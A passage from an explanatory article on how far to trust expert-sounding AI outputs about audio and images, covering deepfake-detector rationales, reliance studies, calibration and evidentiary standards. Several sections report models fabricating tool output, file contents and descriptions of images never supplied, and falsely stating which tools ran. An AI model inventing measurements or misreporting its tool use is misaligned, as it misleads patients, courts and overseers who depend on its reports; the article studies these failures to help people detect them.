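Asking for the localisation does seem to improve detection. PartialEdit is a collection of genuine recordings in which editing software has replaced some parts. On it, VeriSpoof-Base, the version trained on fewer speech collections, caught 99.6% of the fakes when it wrote a rationale first and 78.4% when it answered directly. With the rationale first, it was also right on 98.8% of a sample from In-the-Wild, a collection with more genuine recordings than fakes, so it wasn't calling everything fake. Answering directly was slightly better on that sample, at 99.4%.

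The stated times are less reliable than the verdicts. Xiao and Dang score the times by dividing the overlap between the stated and actual fake stretches by the total time they cover. If the model states 2 to 3 seconds and the fake runs from 2.5 to 3.5, they overlap for 0.5 of 1.5 seconds, which scores 0.33. VeriSpoof scored 0.58 on PartialEdit but only 0.25 on PartialSpoof, where many recordings contain several short fakes. It still gave the right verdict on 91.2% of the PartialSpoof recordings, because the rule requires the model to state only one stretch, even if it is in the wrong place.

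An analyst can still use a stated time to decide where to look. If VeriSpoof marks 3.2 to 4.1 seconds, the analyst can listen to that stretch, compare its background noise with the noise on either side and look for breaks in the spectrogram. The analyst can also ask the model for a direct verdict on the same recording, without a rationale. On PartialEdit, direct verdicts and verdicts given after a rationale agreed only 78.8% of the time. When they differed, the verdict after the rationale was usually right, but a disagreement is still a good reason to examine the recording by hand.

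## How far to rely on an expert-sounding output

Most people who receive a technical answer never run any of these checks. They just read it and decide how much to believe. Several experiments have tested how an explanation affects that decision, but they used general questions, not claims about sound.

### What explanations do to readers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. When the model's answer was right, adding an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% and their confidence from 4.55 to 5.26 on a seven-point scale. When the answer was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy to 17.2%. People who saw explanations were also less likely to ask a follow-up question. Explanations therefore help readers if the model is usually right, but general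 audio models are not usually right when they state a jitter value.

Confidence can also rise with almost no gain in accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. With explanations to read, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations came in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the extra confidence.

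In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, whichever model wrote the explanation.

Quoting sources doesn't solve the problem either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using retrieved passages, model explanations or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale even when they were wrong, and the passages made them more confident than the explanations did.

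Some studies find that explanations have no effect on people's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three groups, about 208 people in all, who made decisions with an AI system's advice. Their average confidence was 5.70 out of 7 with an explanation of the system's verdict, 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty, and 5.78 with no explanation. People were slightly more confident when the system's certainty was high, either because they responded to it or because those cases were easier to judge.

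The evidence on irrelevant technical detail is older and just as mixed. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge two research summaries, one of which included a meaningless equation from an unrelated paper. People tended to rate the summary with the equation higher, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. In 2014 Tal and Wansink reported that 97% of people believed a drug worked when the text included a trivial chart, compared with 68% when it didn't. For *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), Dragicevic and Jansen repeated that experiment four times, with 623 people in all, and found that the chart made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes less.

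Technical-sounding detail doesn't fool everyone, and knowing the subject seems to help. But people often ask a model about jitter because they don't know the subject, so they are the least able to notice when a phrase makes no sense.

### Why vocabulary is weaker evidence from a model

When a person uses "formant spacing" correctly, it is reasonable to assume they have some training, because few people would take the time to learn the term unless they worked with speech. A specialist who invents a measurement also risks their reputation, because a colleague can ask to see the spectrogram. A language model has no career at risk and can write the same words just as easily whether or not anything has been measured.

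Suppose 90% of phoneticians would use "local jitter" correctly in a report, but only 5% of other people would. Seeing it used correctly then multiplies the odds that the writer is a phonetician by 18. Now suppose a model uses the term in 90% of its answers when a tool has measured jitter, and in 80% when no tool has. Seeing the term then multiplies the odds that jitter was measured by only about 1.1.

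Correct vocabulary is still fair evidence that a model knows the subject in general, and a good reason to let it explain jitter or write a Praat script. But it does little to show that the model applied that knowledge to a particular recording. In SEAR, the Gemini model's wording compared well with the other models', but its choices of measured values were worse than guessing.

Details that remain hard to fake, such as the correct pitch of an unusual voice or the exact time of a click, deserve more weight than any amount of terminology.

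### Listeners who measure nothing

A description can be reliable even if no instrument was involved. Speech therapists and doctors rate voices by ear, often on the GRBAS scale, which scores overall grade of hoarseness, roughness, breathiness, asthenia (weakness) and strain from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). A clinician might write "G2 R1 B2 A0 S1" without measuring any vocal fold cycles. Researchers often judge acoustic measures by how well they match such ratings. In a recording of spontaneous speech, a trained listener may well be a better guide to hoarseness than Praat's jitter values, which are unstable for that kind of speech.

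A model's description of a voice could be useful in the same way. If the model calls a voice breathy, that may be right and may help someone choose a microphone or decide to see a doctor. But human ratings have two advantages over most model descriptions.

Anyone who reads a rating such as "B2" knows that a person listened and chose a number from a four-point scale. "Elevated jitter" reads as a measurement, so if nothing was measured, a reader will give it the wrong kind of trust even if the voice really is rough. A simple remedy is to remove the measurement terms and see what is left. "The voice sounds rough" is a reasonable conclusion from listening, and a reader can play the recording and agree or disagree.

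Second, researchers have studied how often listeners disagree. On the GRBAS scale, listeners generally agree better on overall grade than on strain. In experiments in the 1990s, Kreiman and Gerratt found that listeners agree fairly well about voices that are nearly normal or severely disordered, and much less about voices in between. A clinician who rates a voice in the middle of the scale can therefore expect some colleagues to choose a different number.

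Raw agreement can flatter listeners, because they sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians rate 100 voices and give the same grade to 70. If they would match on 40 by chance, given how often each uses each grade, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5. A rater who gives every voice a 1, for mildly hoarse, may often match the clinicians if most of the voices are mildly hoarse, but will have a kappa of 0.

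The same test works for a model. Someone could have a panel rate 50 or more varied voices, have the model rate each voice several times, and calculate the model's agreement with the panel and with itself. If its kappa with the panel is close to the kappa between panel members, its ratings deserve about as much trust as theirs. Without such a test, the model's accuracy is unknown, and there is little reason to expect it to be high, since people clearly outscored every system in SonicBench.

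### Images that never arrived

Models also describe images they never received. The newest models do better on related tests but still sometimes invent missing material. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists cases in which the model fabricated program output, file contents or missing inputs. Across about 3,200 simulated investigations, Opus 5's score for misrepresenting files, tool results or earlier messages was slightly worse than those of recent Claude models, but the difference was within the expected noise. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, released in April, responded correctly to 89.5% of requests for a tool it didn't have and 91.8% of prompts that referred to missing material.

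Those tests cover many kinds of input, while *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) focuses on images. It tested ten open models, pairing each question with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), and an unrelated image. When given the blank image or the wrong one of the same kind, the models answered 45% to 88% of the time as if they had the correct image.

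The team's explanation starts from the way such models learn. Training rewards a model for making the correct answer likely. Let A be the answer, V the image and Q the question, and let H stand for the average uncertainty that remains. The benefit of using the image is then

best loss without the image − best loss with it = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

The right-hand side is the information the image adds once the model has the question. If "yes" and "no" are equally common answers to a type of question, a perfectly informative image adds 1 bit. If "yes" is correct 90% of the time, the same image adds only 0.47 bits, so a model that ignores it loses less. Ordinary training data also contains no missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn how to handle them.

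This suggests adding blank or wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer. After this training, which was the second of two stages, the models treated such images as valid evidence in only 3% to 18% of cases. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right kind. The models also refused some valid images, and the rate varied from 3.5% to 25% across four runs of the same recipe on one model. Training the model on ordinary refusals didn't have the same effect. The mathematical argument isn't specific to pictures, so it should apply to recordings too, although the experiments didn't include any.

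Leading commercial models had the same problem at the end of 2025. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions in 20 categories about images, without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images over 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that people often use when testing models, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

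The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the commercial models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, using only patterns in the questions. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those written for the real images. A model that has never received an image can therefore score well and explain its answers convincingly.

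A single answer about an image can't show whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers given with and without the image, and Asadi and colleagues recommend comparing many answers from each condition. If removing the image barely changes the answers, they weren't based on it. Someone can test answers about a recording the same way, by asking with and without the audio.

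Progress between versions has been uneven. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) reported a test with questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. The older o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 only 9%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) used a modified version of CharXiv and found that GPT-5.1 attempted an answer in about 34% of cases. Its successor, GPT-5.2, attempted one in 88.8% of cases when the prompt had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and in 54% when the rules were more lenient.

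OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the model's stricter obedience to the format, but that can't explain all of it, because the rate also rose by 20 points under the lenient rules. Anyone who asks for measurements in a form or table should still allow "not measured" as an answer, because a field that accepts only a number encourages the model to supply one.

The same system card shows why an average can mislead. In a large sample of ordinary conversations, OpenAI found deception in 1.6% of cases for GPT-5.2, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This included false statements about which tools had run or what they had returned. A model with a low average rate can still invent an answer most of the time when a particular input is missing.

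### Intervals and sizes in medical images

Invented medical findings can be unusual and alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, including electrocardiograms, without attaching any images. They repeated the request 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this happens because people publish images that show something noteworthy.

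Readings from electrocardiograms need the same checks as readings from sound. On a standard printout, which moves at 25 mm per second, one small square is 40 milliseconds wide. One commonly reported quantity is the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover. It depends on heart rate, so doctors often correct it with Bazett's formula:

QTc = QT / √RR

where RR is the time between beats in seconds. At 75 beats a minute, RR is 0.8. A QT interval of 380 ms then gives a corrected value of 425 ms, but misreading the QT interval by one small square, as 420 ms, gives 470 ms. A common upper limit for men is 450 ms, so this small error would turn a normal result into an abnormal one. If a model states only the corrected value, a reader should ask for QT, RR and the lead (the view of the heart) that it used. Many machines also print their own intervals at the top of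 the page, which makes a comparison easy.

The original file of a CT scan records how many millimetres each pixel covers, so a spot in the lung that is 12 pixels wide at 0.7 mm per pixel measures 8.4 mm. A screenshot usually lacks that record, and resizing it changes the number of pixels. Without a scale bar or another reference, nobody can calculate the spot's size in millimetres from the screenshot, just as nobody can calculate the loudness of a room from an ordinary audio file. Guidelines recommend different follow-up for solid lung nodules below 6 mm and above 8 mm, so an invented size can change a patient's treatment.

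### What "98% confidence" would require

A stated confidence that matches how often the verdicts are right is *calibrated*. Checking this takes a record of many verdicts on recordings whose true status someone knows, such as this invented record of 500:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 5 points |
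| 95% | 150 | 120 | 80% | 15 points |
| 98% | 200 | 164 | 82% | 16 points |

In this record, verdicts given with 98% confidence were right about 82% of the time. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of verdicts in each row, is 11.9 points. Higher stated figures do go with more accurate verdicts, so they have some value, but a reader should replace each one with the share of verdicts at that level that proved right.

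Showing that a model is highly accurate takes many test recordings. If it makes no mistakes in 20 verdicts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 2% would take about 150 verdicts without a mistake.

Even a well-calibrated model may be unable to detect fakes. If 2% of the recordings in a collection are fake, a model that always answers "authentic, 98%" is perfectly calibrated but detects none of them. A record of the model's performance therefore has to show results for genuine and fake recordings separately.

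The share of fakes among the recordings also affects how often a "fake" verdict is right. Suppose a detector is right about 98% of genuine recordings and 98% of fakes. Among 10,000 recordings of which 100 are fake, it catches 98 of the fakes but also flags 198 of the 9,900 genuine recordings, so only about a third of its "fake" verdicts are right. If half of the recordings are fake, 98% of those verdicts are right. A useful track record therefore comes from recordings similar to the one in question, with a similar share of fakes, and from the same version of the model with the same prompt.

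### Audio production, voice health and court evidence

How much checking a claim needs depends on what happens if it is wrong, and on whether anyone would notice.

| Use | Accept as a description | Recompute | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio production | "Boomy" or "harsh"; equaliser settings to try | Loudness, peak level and anything else in a delivery specification | Sound levels in the original room |
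| Voice health | "Hoarse" or "breathy", as a note for an appointment | Pitch, jitter and harmonics-to-noise ratio, on a steady vowel | A diagnosis, or reassurance that nothing is wrong |
| Court evidence | A moment in the recording to examine | Every figure, by someone who can testify about it | A verdict or confidence figure from the model alone |

Most mistakes in audio production are easy to undo. Someone can try Gemini's equaliser settings on Rosehill's voice, listen, and revert them. Matching the loudness of the two versions first helps, because people tend to prefer the louder one. But audio for delivery has to meet set limits. European broadcasters, for instance, normally require an average loudness of −23 LUFS, a unit that weights the sound roughly as the ear does. A free loudness meter gives the value within seconds, so there is no reason to rely on a model's estimate.

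In voice health, false reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm. If a model reports "normal jitter", someone with a growth on the vocal folds could be persuaded to delay seeing a doctor. US guidelines advise doctors to examine the larynx if hoarseness hasn't improved within four weeks, or sooner if they suspect a serious cause, and this advice applies whatever the jitter value. A model's description can still help a patient explain what has changed. To track their voice over time, the patient can record the same vowel with the same microphone at the same distance and measure each recording with a program such as Praat. A speech therapist or doctor should interpret the results.

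Court evidence requires the most care, because a wrong verdict can cost someone their freedom, and the judge and jury may not be able to check it. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Under the wording in force since December 2023, the party that calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony meets four conditions:

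- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact.
- The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects "a reliable application of the principles and methods to the facts of the case".

If nobody measured jitter, "jitter in high-frequency regions" would have no data behind it and would fail the second condition. A Praat log would provide data, but the expert would still have to show that jitter reliably separates genuine voices from synthetic ones, and that taking a value from free speech is a proper use of the measure. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors a judge can consider. A table of past verdicts would help a judge assess that rate, unlike a bare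 "98%".

Nguyen and colleagues argue that experts need step-by-step explanations for a detector's output to meet standards such as Rule 702. An explanation gives opposing lawyers something to test, but the rule's conditions concern data and reliability. The team's own results show that a rationale can look coherent even when the verdict is wrong.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's four conditions to machine output presented in court without an expert to explain it. The draft would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments, which would include a thermometer but probably not a language model.

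A model can still help a forensic analyst decide where to look, as VeriSpoof's stated times can. But the analyst has to confirm any finding in the original file and report it under their own name. If they find nothing, the model's suggestion should not appear in the report as evidence, although they may need to disclose that they used a model.

### What to require in a technical output

For any figure that matters, the output should state seven things. The entries below describe an invented measurement:

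- **Quantity:** local jitter, since "jitter" alone could mean any of five measures
- **Value:** 1.12
- **Unit:** per cent of the mean period
- **Method:** Praat, run through Parselmouth, with the version number and the code
- **Settings:** pitch range 75–300 Hz; periods between 0.1 and 20 ms; neighbouring periods differing by a factor of no more than 1.3
- **Time span:** 0.5 to 2.5 seconds of vowel.wav, a steady "ah", with the file's hash
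- **Uncertainty:** 1.04% in the first half of that span and 1.20% in the second
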